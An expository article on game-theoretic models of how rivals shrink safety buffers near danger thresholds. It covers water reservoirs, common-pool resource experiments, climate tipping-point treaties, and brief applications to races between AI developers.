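# How a rival's pace shrinks the safety buffer in races toward a danger threshold

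## Safety buffers, danger thresholds and rivals

Many systems tolerate use up to some level and collapse beyond it. Farmers and towns can pump fresh water from a coastal reservoir for decades, until the water table falls so far that the sea seeps in and spoils what remains. Lakes, fish stocks and parts of the climate system have similar limits. The development of artificial intelligence (AI) may have one too, at the point where systems become too capable for the available safety measures. The *danger threshold* is the level of use or capability beyond which a disaster becomes possible or certain. The *safety buffer* is the gap that a player, or all players together, leave below it. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a player can be a person, a company or a state.

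A single player approaching a danger threshold only has to weigh the gains from going further against the chance of disaster. The problem is harder when several players approach the same threshold, because all of them would suffer from the disaster, each gains from going further or arriving sooner, and none controls the others. The best safety buffer for each player then depends on how far and how fast it expects its rivals to go. Economists have studied this problem for natural resources and the climate, and since 2013 researchers have also studied it for races between AI developers.

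### A player with no rivals

Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, describes a reservoir that holds R units of water and refills every period, as long as use in that period stays at or below a threshold T. Any use above T ruins it for good. A lone user who knows T can sensibly either drain the reservoir at once or take exactly T in every period. If u(x) is the benefit of using x units, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to a benefit one period later, then taking T forever is worth u(T)/(1 − β) and draining the reservoir is worth u(R). When u is the square root and β is 0.8, taking T forever is better if T is more than a twenty-fifth of R.

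The user then goes right up to the threshold and leaves no buffer, because stopping short would give up water in every period without preventing anything. This is harmless only because the user knows where the threshold is and can approach it in steps small enough to stop on it. Even with a known threshold, the user needs some buffer if use changes in large jumps, if the gauge is inaccurate, or if the water keeps falling for a while after the pumps stop.

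Uncertainty about where the threshold lies is a more basic reason to leave a buffer. Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2025), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, describe the trade-off behind a line of research that dates back to Kemp (1976). Heavier use allows more consumption now and provides information about where the tipping point lies, but it also makes the system tip sooner.

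Diekert solves an example. The user believes that the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and A, with every place equally likely, and has not yet used the resource. Taking d units yields √d at once. It yields √d in every later period as well, provided that the threshold lies above d, which has probability 1 − d/A. The whole plan is therefore worth

√d + (β/(1 − β)) · (1 − d/A) · √d,

and this is largest at d = A/(3β). With β at 0.8, a strong preference for the present, the user goes 42 percent of the way up the range and leaves the upper 58 percent alone. A user with almost unlimited patience stops at one third.

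The *rational buffer*, the one that maximises a player's own expected payoff, does not guarantee safety. Even the most patient user in this example, who faces no rival, accepts a one-in-three chance of ruining the resource.

Small steps, which made the buffer unnecessary when the user knew the threshold, don't help when the threshold is unknown. Surviving a step shows that the new level is safe, but not how near the threshold is. Splitting the same distance into ten steps leaves the total risk unchanged and delays the benefit, so Diekert's user takes one step and then never moves again. The more the user already has, the less reason it has to move. If earlier use has shown 38 percent of the range to be safe, the best step is zero. A step of the same size also becomes riskier as more of the range proves safe. A step of a tenth of the range carries a 10 percent risk from the bottom, and a 20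 percent risk once the lower half has proved safe.

These results assume that the user controls the level exactly. Décamps and colleagues add random shocks to the reserves, such as a run of bad weather. In their model, the user runs no immediate risk while reserves stay above their historic low, because that low has already proved safe. Caution under uncertainty is common in this literature, but for some values of their model's inputs, the user does best to find the tipping point as fast as possible.

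### Needed and rational buffers

A rival's speed affects two quantities that are easy to confuse. One is the *needed buffer*, the distance from the threshold that would keep everyone below it. Suppose players can measure their position only every three months and together advance two units a month. They must stop at least six units short to be sure of not crossing between measurements. If a faster rival raises the joint advance to four units a month, they must stop at least twelve units short.

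Some AI companies reason this way about their own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of testing more often, or moving its alert threshold, if the rate of progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. The assessment criticizes the developer for not explaining what the buffer is or what determines how often it tests.

The calculation also holds only if every player stops. If the rival keeps going, a player that halts early can delay the crossing of the danger threshold but not prevent it, however wide its own buffer is.

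A faster rival can widen the buffer that safety requires, but it usually narrows the buffer that a player has reason to keep. One reason is that the rival can take any room the player leaves. In Diekert's example, two users who each look after their own interest go 50 percent of the way up the range together, while a lone user would stop at 42 percent. A prize for finishing first gives players another reason not to slow down. A player that expects its rival to cause a disaster anyway also has less of a future to protect by holding back.

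Many models of AI races have no explicit threshold, and the buffer consists of precautions that slow development. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), for example, firms divide scarce resources between safety and sooner reaching artificial general intelligence, which is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The same tension arises there between the buffer firms need and the buffer it is rational for them to keep.

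### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others choose. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others', so no player can do better by changing its strategy alone (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory*).

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each either keeps a safety buffer or drops it to go faster. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one drops its buffer, it has an 80 percent chance of winning. Each dropped buffer adds an independent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table gives one developer's expected payoff when that chance is 20 percent and when it is 40 percent.

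| The rival | Keep (20% danger) | Drop (20% danger) | Keep (40% danger) | Drop (40% danger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its buffer | 50 | 64 | 50 | 48 |
| drops its buffer | 16 | 32 | 12 | 18 |

At 20 percent, each developer does better by dropping the buffer, whatever its rival does. Both drop it and expect 32 each, although each would have had 50 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

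At 40 percent danger there are two equilibria, because a developer does better to keep its buffer if its rival keeps one (50 against 48) and to drop it if its rival drops its own (18 against 12). This is a stag hunt, in which two hunters catch a deer if both stay at their posts, but each goes after a hare if he doubts the other. The developer's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do. Keeping the buffer is better regardless of the rival's choice only when the danger exceeds 60 percent.

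Players need not calculate any of this in advance. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) suggests that teams could reach an equilibrium gradually, each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others' reductions.

### Danger that builds up over time

The example puts all the danger into one moment. Many models spread it over time with a *hazard rate*, the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives a simple case in which a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard H of 0.12. The probability of a disaster within the year is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the monthly hazard applies only if no disaster has happened yet.

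When danger is modeled as a hazard rate, moving slowly still carries risk. Gan separates the hazard of using a system of a given capability, which accumulates each month, from the hazard of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each advance. A developer that pauses avoids the second hazard but still faces the first. Whether the pause lowers the total hazard depends on how much safety research accomplishes in the meantime.

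Diekert objects to hazard rates in the study of natural resources because, if the rate stays above zero whatever anyone does, disaster is certain in the long run, even for users who have stopped altogether. Diekert finds it more realistic that a level that has proved safe remains safe. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) combines a hazard rate with a threshold for AI. The hazard is zero while capabilities stay at or below a threshold that rises as safety work progresses, and positive above it. *Pacing*, advancing no faster than safety measures improve, can therefore keep capabilities exactly at the threshold without risk, with a buffer of zero. *Racing*, advancing at full speed whatever the risk, takes capabilities steadily further above the threshold.

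### Whose advance creates the danger

The models disagree about whose behaviour produces the danger, which is more consequential than when the danger arises. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, drew a related distinction for public goods, which are benefits that everyone shares regardless of who contributes. The amount of such a good may depend on the sum of all contributions, on the smallest or on the largest, and the incentive to contribute differs in each case. Models of danger thresholds fall into three groups.

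In some races, the danger depends on the sum of everyone's advances. In Diekert's reservoir, for example, the water table responds to total pumping. Gan likewise adds the hazards of all laboratories into one total that threatens each of them.

In other models, only the *capability frontier* matters, meaning the capability of the most advanced player. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by how far the leader is above the safety threshold, so a follower adds no danger until it takes the lead. If restraint is treated as a public good, this resembles Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, because everyone is only as safe as the least restrained player allows. Hirshleifer found that people neglect a public good less under this rule than when contributions are simply added together, because each person can limit the total.

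In a third group, the danger comes from whoever finishes first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, whether the race ends in success or disaster depends only on the winning team's precautions.

Suppose again that a dropped buffer carries a 20 percent danger, and that one of the two developers has already dropped its own. If dangers add up, the other developer faces a total risk of 20 percent if it keeps its buffer and 36 percent if it drops it, so keeping it lowers the risk by 16 percentage points. If only the frontier counts, the rival has already set the risk at 20 percent, and keeping the buffer does not lower it. If the winner's precautions determine the risk, keeping the buffer helps only in the one case in five where the careful developer wins, and the risk falls from 20 percent to 16. How a rival's pace should change a player's buffer therefore depends on which of these descriptions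 fits.

### Two claims about rivals

People often claim that competition in such races can drive safety buffers to zero. This is worrying when players need room or precautions but their best response to a fast rival is to have none. A zero buffer is not always dangerous, however. A lone user at a threshold it can locate is perfectly safe without any room, and so are two firms that pace exactly along Fudenberg and Koh's threshold.

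The other claim is that a *unilateral buffer*, one that a player keeps without its rivals promising to do the same, can raise the total risk. Two weaker complaints often accompany this claim. Gan reports the industry's objection that a laboratory which slows down may lose commercial leadership, but that loss would harm the laboratory and doesn't show that anyone else is in more danger. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* warns that the company's protections will reduce risk for society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones. That would limit how much one company's restraint could help, but it wouldn't make the restraint harmful.

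Lone restraint can do harm only if the lead passes to a player whose advance is more dangerous, or if rivals speed up because someone else has slowed down. Neither happens in the example of the two developers, because they are equally careful and choose at the same moment. One developer's buffer does not increase the danger there under any of the three descriptions. A *common rule*, a speed limit that binds every player at once, would prevent both effects.

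## Drawing on a shared resource of unknown size

When danger depends on everyone's combined use, a player who takes less lowers the total, but the others may respond by taking more. Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman (1990), in *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players*, studied this problem with a game in which several players privately request points from a shared pool. The players know only that the pool's size lies between a and b, with every size equally likely. If the requests add up to no more than the pool, each player gets what it asked for; otherwise, everyone gets nothing.

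The size of the pool is the danger threshold. It is at most b, so the players' joint safety buffer is b minus their total request. A total of a or less is certainly safe, and a total of b is certain to overdraw the pool.

### What one player should ask for

Suppose the others together ask for R and one player asks for x. If the total is above a, the chance that the pool is large enough is (b − R − x)/(b − a). A player who cares only about its average winnings therefore wants to maximise

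x · (b − R − x)/(b − a).

The others take R in total, which leaves room of b − R below the top of the range, b. The player splits this room into the part it takes, x, and the part it leaves, which determines its chance of getting anything. Its expected payoff is proportional to the product of the two parts. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the player's best response is to take half the room, x = (b − R)/2, and leave the other half as a buffer.

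So each extra unit the others take reduces the player's own request and the buffer by half a unit each. The numbers below are for a = 0 and b = 100.

| Others ask for | Best response | Total | Buffer | Chance of overdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 60 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80% |

When rivals ask for more, a player asks for less, but the reduction is too small to keep the risk from rising. Economists say a game has *strategic substitutes* when higher consumption by others lowers a player's own best level of consumption (Aflaki, 2010, *The Effect of Environmental Uncertainty on the Tragedy of the Commons*).

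The same arithmetic applies to restraint. If one of two players commits to taking 10 units less, its rival takes 5 units more and the total falls by 5. Four rivals who also adjust to one another would together take 8 units more, so the total would fall by only 2. A unilateral buffer therefore always lowers the risk once the total is above a, but only slightly when there are many rivals.

Requests carry no risk while the total is below a, so a player always gains by asking for more until the total reaches a. Suppose that a is 80 and b is 100. If the others ask for 40, taking half of what is left below b would bring the total only to 70, so the player asks for 40 and the total is exactly 80. If the others ask for 70, asking for 10 would be safe, but the player does better on average by asking for 15, with a one-in-four chance of getting nothing.

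### How many players can stop at the safe level

If n players all ask for the same amount x, each player's rivals ask for (n − 1)x in total. Putting this into the best response gives x = b/(n + 1). The players together then ask for nb/(n + 1), which leaves a buffer of b/(n + 1). With a = 0, a lone player leaves half the range, two players leave a third and nine leave a tenth.

The players stop at the safe level a if this total is no greater than a, so that a ≥ nb/(n + 1). Equivalently, a/n ≥ b − a, so each player's equal share of the safe amount must be at least as large as the uncertain range. At the safe level, taking one more unit adds 1/(b − a) to a player's chance of losing its whole share. A player with a large share therefore has reason to stop, but the shares shrink as the number of players grows.

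With a = 80 and b = 100, four players have shares of 20. Taking one more unit would bring a 5 percent chance of losing 20 units, which just cancels the gain, so they stop at 80. Five players have shares of 16, and the same 5 percent chance means an average loss of 0.8 units, so they continue to a total of about 83, with a risk of about 17 percent. Nine players reach 90, with a risk of 50 percent. Each then gets 5 units on average, but would have had almost 9 for certain if all had stopped at 80.

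Even two players can fail to stop at a total of 80 if their shares are too unequal. A split of 60 and 20 is an equilibrium, but with 70 and 10 the second player has so little to lose that it would rather ask for 15.

The danger also increases when one player moves first. When a is 0 and b is 100, two players who choose at the same moment each ask for 33 and run a risk of 67 percent. If one player can announce its request first, its best request is 50. The other then asks for 25, and the risk rises to 75 percent. The first player's average winnings rise from 11.1 to 12.5, while the second player's fall to 6.25.

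### Expecting the others to overdraw

In these examples, the buffer shrinks gradually as rivals take more, but it can also disappear because of what players expect. A player who believes the others will together ask for b or more expects to get nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to hold back. If all players believe this and make large requests, their beliefs are correct. For example, when b = 100, five players asking for 25 each are in equilibrium, because any four of them already ask for 100 in total.

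Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Risk-Taking in the Commons*, call these equilibria "dreadful" and note that they exist even when everyone knows the size of the pool. No player can escape alone, but a group could by cutting its requests together. The equilibrium also depends on players being nearly certain that the others will leave no room. Restraint doesn't change a player's payoff there, so even a slight chance that the others will leave some room makes a modest request the better choice.

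An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that milder pessimism can be enough to make players take risks. In *Collective Dangerous Behavior*, Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2013) had 138 students in Bern play in groups of three with a pool of either 6 or 12 units. If two members together ask for more than 6, the group can no longer stay within the safe total, and the third does best to bring the total up to 12.

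In one version, the pool had only a 30 percent chance of containing 12 units. Sharing the safe 6 units equally would have given each of the three players 2 for certain, whereas sharing 12 would have given each an average of only 1.2. Yet participants expected the other two to ask for more than 6 in 63 percent of cases. Only 16 of 110 group totals came to exactly 6 in equilibrium, and 10 came to 12. Most of the others fell between 6 and 12, so those groups took the full risk without claiming the full reward.

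No group settled on the safe total when the chance of a large pool was 50 or 70 percent. This is weaker evidence of failure, because sharing 12 then paid at least as much on average as sharing the safe total. Bochet and colleagues attribute the risky requests mainly to pessimism about the other players. But this pessimism is not inevitable. In their 2019 experiment, 70 percent of outcomes were equilibria when the chance of a large pool was 30 percent, and cautious play became more common as that chance fell. Coordination failed most often, in about 72 percent of cases, when the chance of a large pool was 70 percent.

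In *Dilemmas, coordination and defection*, Maas, Goemans and colleagues (2017) likewise found in a laboratory experiment that uncertainty about a tipping point made coordination harder and destruction of the resource more likely. Taxes and fines reduced use and prevented destruction. These measures change every player's incentives at once, so players who hold back have less reason to fear that others will take what they leave.

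### Laboratory tests of the original game

The theory predicts that the players' total request first falls and then rises as the pool's size becomes more uncertain. Widening the range of possible sizes around a fixed average lowers the minimum, a, and raises the maximum, b. While the range is narrow, players request a in total, so the total falls as the range widens. Once the range is wide enough for them to take risks, the total depends on b and rises. For five players and an average pool of 500, the change comes at a width of about 91. The table gives the predictions for the widths that Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman used in their experiments.

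| Width of range | Possible pool sizes | Predicted total | Chance of overdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| 10 | 495–505 | 495 | 0% |
| 70 | 465–535 | 465 | 0% |
| 200 | 400–600 | 500 | 50% |
| 380 | 310–690 | 575 | 70% |
| 500 | 250–750 | 625 | 75% |
| 560 | 220–780 | 650 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0–1,000 | 833 | 83% |

The 1990 experiment used groups of five, 30 separate rounds and widths of 0, 500 and 1,000. Requests rose with the width, and so did participants' estimates of what the others would ask for. Participants also overestimated the pool more as the range widened, even though the average stayed at 500. The theory predicts larger requests even if people estimate the pool correctly, because b rises with the width. But overestimating the pool could also lead people to request more, so larger requests alone are weak evidence that people reason as the model assumes.

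In *Common pool resource dilemmas under uncertainty* (1995), the three researchers tested for the predicted dip using widths of 10, 70, 200, 380 and 560, and concluded that their experiments supported the model's main qualitative predictions. Mantilla's survey of 33 experimental studies, *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas* (2018), is less favourable. Participants reacted less to the width than the theory predicts, and only 31 of 60 followed the pattern of a fall and then a rise. The rise at large widths is better supported than the fall.

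Other results depart further from the theory. In the 1990 experiment, members of the same group were paid different amounts per point. Multiplying a player's winnings by a constant does not change the player's best response, yet a participant paid twice as much per point as another asked for only about 70 percent as many points. Budescu and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to even out earnings.

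In *Positional order and group size effects in resource dilemmas with uncertain resources* (1995), they also tested the effect of moving early. Participants made their requests in an order that everyone knew, but could not see earlier requests. They had no more information than players who choose simultaneously, so in theory the order should not have mattered, but those who came earlier asked for more. Mantilla adds that participants expected others to exploit an early position.

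Researchers still disagree about why uncertainty makes people ask for more. Some experiments that Mantilla reviews point to wishful thinking about the size of the pool, and others to differences in character. In one study, competitive and individualistic people asked for more as the pool's size became more uncertain, while cooperative and altruistic people did not. An unclear limit may make it harder to recognise a fair share, leaving people freer to follow their own inclinations.

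Repeating the game does not necessarily produce more restraint. In *Time and uncertainty in resource dilemmas*, Botelho and colleagues (2014) ended the game as soon as a group overdrew the pool, so every player stood to lose future rounds. Their model has a symmetric equilibrium in which the resource survives if the players know the threshold. But when the threshold was uncertain, participants requested large amounts early, as if they expected others to end the game soon, and more uncertainty led to faster depletion.

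Real users may not know how many rivals they have. In an experiment that Mantilla describes, people asked for less when their group could have anywhere from three to seven members than when it had exactly five. Kidwai and de Oliveira (2020), in *Threshold and Group Size Uncertainty in Common-pool Resources*, found that reducing uncertainty about both the threshold and the number of users raised expected earnings. Brookins and Watts (2025), in *Group Size and Threshold Uncertainty in Common-Pool Resource Dilemmas*, worked out the equilibria with both kinds of uncertainty and compared them with data from two experiments. The predictions did not match the data, mostly because of pessimistic behaviour that the model leaves out.

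### Players who dislike risk

So far, players have cared only about average winnings. Aflaki sets the benefit of x units to x to the power c, where c below 1 means the player dislikes risk. The best response is then to take a fraction c/(1 + c) of the room the others leave. When c is one half, which gives the square-root benefit in Diekert's example, a lone player takes a third of the range, as Diekert's most patient user does.

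Risk-averse players leave a wider buffer, and more of them can stop at the safe level. With c at one quarter, five players facing a range from 0 to 100 request a total of 56, compared with 83 for risk-neutral players. When the pool lies between 80 and 100, up to sixteen risk-averse players can stop at 80, compared with four risk-neutral ones. As uncertainty grows, total use still falls and then rises, but it starts rising at a wider range. For five risk-averse players and an average pool of 500, this happens when the range is about 286 wide.

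Aflaki identifies two conditions under which more uncertainty can reduce use even among players who are already taking risks. One is that excess use wears the resource down gradually instead of destroying it at once. In Aflaki's example, the effect is small and appears just beyond the point where players start to take risks.

The other condition is a strong dislike of not knowing the probabilities themselves. Suppose the pool's minimum size is 0 and its maximum is somewhere between 80 and 120. Players who plan for the worst case act as if the maximum were 80. Five such players who otherwise care only about their average payoff request a total of 67, instead of the 83 they would request if they knew the maximum was 100. Budescu and colleagues gave their participants the exact probabilities, so their experiments do not test this case.

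### Players who weigh losses more heavily than gains

Hota, Garg and Sundaram (2016), in *Fragility of the commons under prospect-theoretic risk attitudes*, study a related game in which players invest in a shared resource that becomes more likely to fail as total investment grows. If the resource fails, players lose what they invested. The paper models players' choices with prospect theory, which describes how people judge risky choices and allows a loss to weigh more than an equal gain. Under certain assumptions about returns and failure, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and having more players makes failure more likely.

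Pelekis, Promponas and colleagues (2021), in *A Fragile multi-CPR Game*, set out the payoffs in detail. A simple case follows from them. Suppose that the resource doubles every investment if it survives, that it fails with probability X² when total investment is X, and that each player gives a loss k times the weight of an equal gain. For n identical players, the chance of failure at equilibrium is

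(1/(1 + k)) · (n/(n + 2)).

If losses and gains weigh the same, this is 17 percent for one player, 25 percent for two and 42 percent for ten. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the figures fall to 11, 17 and 28 percent. Loss aversion makes the resource safer here, but additional players still reduce the protection.

Purdue University's *Game theory research reveals fragility of common resources* (2016) says the findings show that people overuse shared resources more than classical models predict. As the example shows, loss aversion alone does not have this effect. The published abstract makes the narrower claim that *differences* in loss aversion between players raise the chance of failure.

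In the same example with two players, the resource fails with a probability of 17 percent if both give losses double weight. If one gives losses the same weight as gains and the other gives them triple weight, the average weight is still two, but the probability rises to 19 percent. The less cautious player invests five times as much as the other, and its extra investment more than replaces what the cautious player withholds. If the cautious player gives losses at least five times the weight of gains, it invests nothing. Hota, Garg and Sundaram likewise found in *Resource Sharing Games with Failures and Heterogeneous Risk Attitudes* that risk-averse players are pushed out of a shared resource.

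The cautious player's restraint still makes the resource less likely to fail. If that player also gave losses no extra weight, the chance of failure would be 25 percent instead of 19 percent.

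## Climate tipping points in theory and in the laboratory

Countries that emit greenhouse gases also share a resource of unknown size, the warming that the climate can absorb before part of it, such as the Greenland ice sheet, tips into irreversible decline. Unlike the players in the pool game, they must pay to stay below the danger threshold, by cutting emissions. They can also talk and sign treaties before they act. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) asked whether fear of a tipping point could make such treaties work. The answer depends on how precisely the countries know where the tipping point lies.

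### When countries know the threshold

In Barrett's model, each of N countries chooses how much to cut. Cutting q units costs a country cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. Each unit that anyone cuts also gives every country a benefit b, because it slows ordinary, gradual warming. If the total cut Q falls short of a required amount M, every country suffers a catastrophic loss X. A country's payoff is therefore

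bQ − cq²/2, minus X if Q is less than M.

A country with no catastrophe to fear cuts b/c units, the point at which one more unit would cost it more than it gains. Suppose that avoiding the catastrophe takes much larger cuts, and that all the other countries cut their equal share, M/N. The last country can do the same, or it can fall back to b/c and let the catastrophe happen. Doing its share is better if

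X ≥ (c/2) · (M/N − b/c)².

The right-hand side is what the country saves by falling back, minus the benefit of slower warming that it gives up. For the countries as a group, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile under a weaker condition, X ≥ (c/2) · (M/N − bN/c)², because the group counts each cut's benefit to all N members.

Barrett gives an example with 20 countries, b and c equal to 1, and a required total cut of 600, or 30 units each. If the other countries do their share, a country gets 600 − 450 = 150 by doing its own and 570.5 − X by cutting only 1 unit, where X is its loss from the catastrophe. It therefore does its share if X is at least 420.5. The group as a whole should avoid the catastrophe if X is above 50, so the countries are in a prisoners' dilemma when X is between 50 and 420.5.

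Above 420.5, the countries face a coordination problem like the stag hunt between two developers. Everyone cutting 30 units is an equilibrium. Everyone cutting 1 unit is also an equilibrium, because no country would make up the other 581 units alone. In the safe equilibrium, the countries cut exactly the required amount and leave no safety buffer.

A treaty can help countries settle on the safe equilibrium. Countries usually have an incentive to leave a treaty to cut emissions, because they still benefit from the others' cuts, but a known threshold can reverse this incentive. Barrett shows this with a game from an experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Six players have €40 each and must pay in €120 together, or each faces a 90 percent chance of losing whatever it has left. A treaty requires each to pay €20. If one player leaves, the other five can pay in €84 and stop. The player who left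 can then do no better than to pay the missing €36, which leaves it with €4 instead of the €20 it would have kept as a member. This works only if the remaining members can commit to the €84 first, an assumption Barrett justifies by the legal principle that treaties bind those who join them.

In the experiment, only five of ten groups raised the €120. Barrett attributes the failures mainly to a rule that barred players from communicating.

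The benefit of slowing gradual warming, b, makes the catastrophe harder to avoid, because a country that abandons its share of the cuts still gains from everyone else's. If b were zero, the two conditions would be the same, and countries could coordinate to avoid any catastrophe worth avoiding. In the example with 20 countries, no treaty in Barrett's model can avoid the catastrophe when X is between 50 and 420.5.

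### When the threshold is uncertain

Uncertainty about the size of the loss, X, makes no difference to countries that care only about average payoffs, because they replace X with its expected value. Uncertainty about the location of the threshold matters much more, because a country that falls slightly short then adds only slightly to the chance of the loss, whereas at a known threshold it would bring on the whole loss.

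Suppose X is 500, so the 20 countries could coordinate on a known requirement of 600. Now let the requirement lie anywhere between 590 and 610, with every value equally likely. To be certain of avoiding the catastrophe, each country must cut 30.5 units. A country that cuts one unit less saves 30, but it gives up 1 in benefits from slower warming and raises the chance of losing 500 by 5 percentage points, an average loss of 25. Every country therefore has reason to cut less, and in the only remaining equilibrium each cuts 1 unit and the catastrophe is certain.

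As a group, the countries would now want to cut 610 units, ten more than before. Barrett stresses that uncertainty can lead countries to do less even when it makes them want to do more together. With these numbers, the safe equilibrium exists only if the range is no wider than about 17 units, less than 3 percent of the required cut.

Even this example is favourable to cooperation, because the range has a definite upper end that countries can aim for. If the probabilities trail off gradually, as in a bell curve, no total is completely safe. Countries may still coordinate on reducing the risk, but only if the loss is very large, the uncertainty is small and there are few countries. Barrett finds that it makes little difference whether extreme values are very unlikely or only fairly unlikely.

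That finding depends on the assumption that countries care only about averages. Weitzman argued that if the worst outcomes are bad enough, and not too improbable, the expected gain from cutting emissions has no limit. Barrett notes that every country would then want to cut as much as it could, whether or not the others did.

### How narrow the uncertainty must be

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the argument with 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten and did not know the game was about the climate. Each player had €11 to spend on up to 20 chips, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought by anyone in the group earned each player €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Each player also had a separate €20, so nobody could end up in debt. Before buying, the players proposed a group total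 and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

When the threshold was 150 chips and everyone bought 15, each player ended with €12.50, not counting the €20. A player who bought nothing while the others bought their 15 would have had €2.75. In another version, the threshold lay anywhere between 100 and 200, and the group could rule out the €15 loss only if everyone bought all 20 chips, which left each player with €10. But a player who skipped the ten expensive chips while the others bought all 20 would have had €18 on average. Skipping them saved €10 and cost €0.50 in group benefits, plus an average of €1.50 from the one-in-ten chance of the loss.

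Eight of ten groups reached the known threshold. Each of the other two failed because a single player bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anywhere between €10 and €20, all ten groups reached the threshold. When the threshold was uncertain, nine groups made the loss inevitable and the tenth reduced its probability only to 93 percent. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, only three of ten groups reduced the risk at all, and the best of them still faced an 80 percent chance of loss.

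Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point at which cooperation returns. If everyone else does their share of the amount that is certain to be enough, a player will do the same if

X ≥ (k − b) · (width of the range),

where k is the cost of an expensive chip. Each chip a player withholds saves k − b, or €0.95, and adds one divided by the width to the chance of losing €15. The dividing line is therefore a range 15 / 0.95 = 15.8 chips wide.

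This condition has the same form as the one for stopping at the safe level of the shared pool, except that in the pool a player can lose only its share, which shrinks as more players join. Here each player loses €15 regardless of the number of players, so adding players does not move the dividing line.

The researchers ran three new versions with 300 more students and compared them with two from the earlier experiment. The average threshold was 150 in every version.

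| Threshold (chips) | Average bought by a group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | 113 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77 | none | 18% |

In the 145–155 version, the six groups that did not make themselves completely safe still had a 30 to 80 percent chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140–160 version, no group had any chance, although one came within a chip of the lower end of the range. Cooperation returned somewhere between a width of 20 and a width of 10, as the theory predicts. The dividing width of 15.8 corresponds to knowing the threshold to within about 5 percent either way. It depends on the stakes in the game, and a loss of €30 would have doubled it.

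Beyond the dividing line, many players still bought the ten cheap chips, although the theory predicted they would buy nothing. The gap between what players proposed and what they bought also grew, much as Barrett's model suggests. As the range widened from zero to 100, the average proposal for the group rose from 152 chips to 166, while the number bought fell by half. In a questionnaire, players facing wide uncertainty said they had used proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

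Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets have a critical threshold between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. This range is wide, but whether it is too wide depends on the costs and losses involved, which the experiments cannot supply. Research into early warning signals, such as a system recovering more slowly from small disturbances, might narrow the range. Barrett warns that these signals can miss a threshold or indicate one that does not exist, and that they appear only when the threshold is close.

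A late warning may still help. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people at an Australian university play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others initially knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, but halfway through, some of them learned a narrower range, either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132.

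| Information | Average paid in | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| No warning | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| Warning: $84–156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| Warning: $108–132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

The more precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but with so few groups, the increase from three successful groups to seven could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe. Most reached the likely threshold but left too little buffer above it.

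### Staying within the range known to be safe

Diekert argues that the sharp contrast between known and unknown thresholds disappears when players use a resource repeatedly. In the reservoir model, N users start from a total use of s, which experience has shown to be safe. Each can keep taking its share, s/N, or take more and risk ruining the reservoir for everyone. If s is large enough, it is an equilibrium for every user to keep taking s/N, even though nobody knows where the threshold lies and the users have signed no agreement.

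Suppose ten users have the square-root benefit and the weight β of 0.8 from the earlier example, and know that 70 percent of the possible range is safe. If each takes 7 percent forever, each gets a payoff of 1.32. A user who takes another 5 percent gets more immediately but creates a one-in-six chance of ruin, and its expected payoff falls to 1.26. Taking all the remaining water yields only 0.61. Each user therefore does best to keep taking 7 percent as long as the others do.

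In this example, the share of the range that users must know to be safe is

((1 − β)N + β) / ((1 − β)N + 3β).

The requirement is 43 percent for two users, 53 percent for five and 64 percent for ten. It is lower when users are more patient. If β is 0.95, it falls to 43 percent for ten users. When the requirement is met, users who pursue their own interests do exactly what they would have agreed to do together.

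When it fails, they can be far more reckless than a lone user. If ten users with β = 0.8 know that half the range is safe, they together go on to 75 percent and accept a 50 percent chance of ruin, whereas a lone user would stop at half. If they know that less than a fifth is safe, they drain the reservoir at once.

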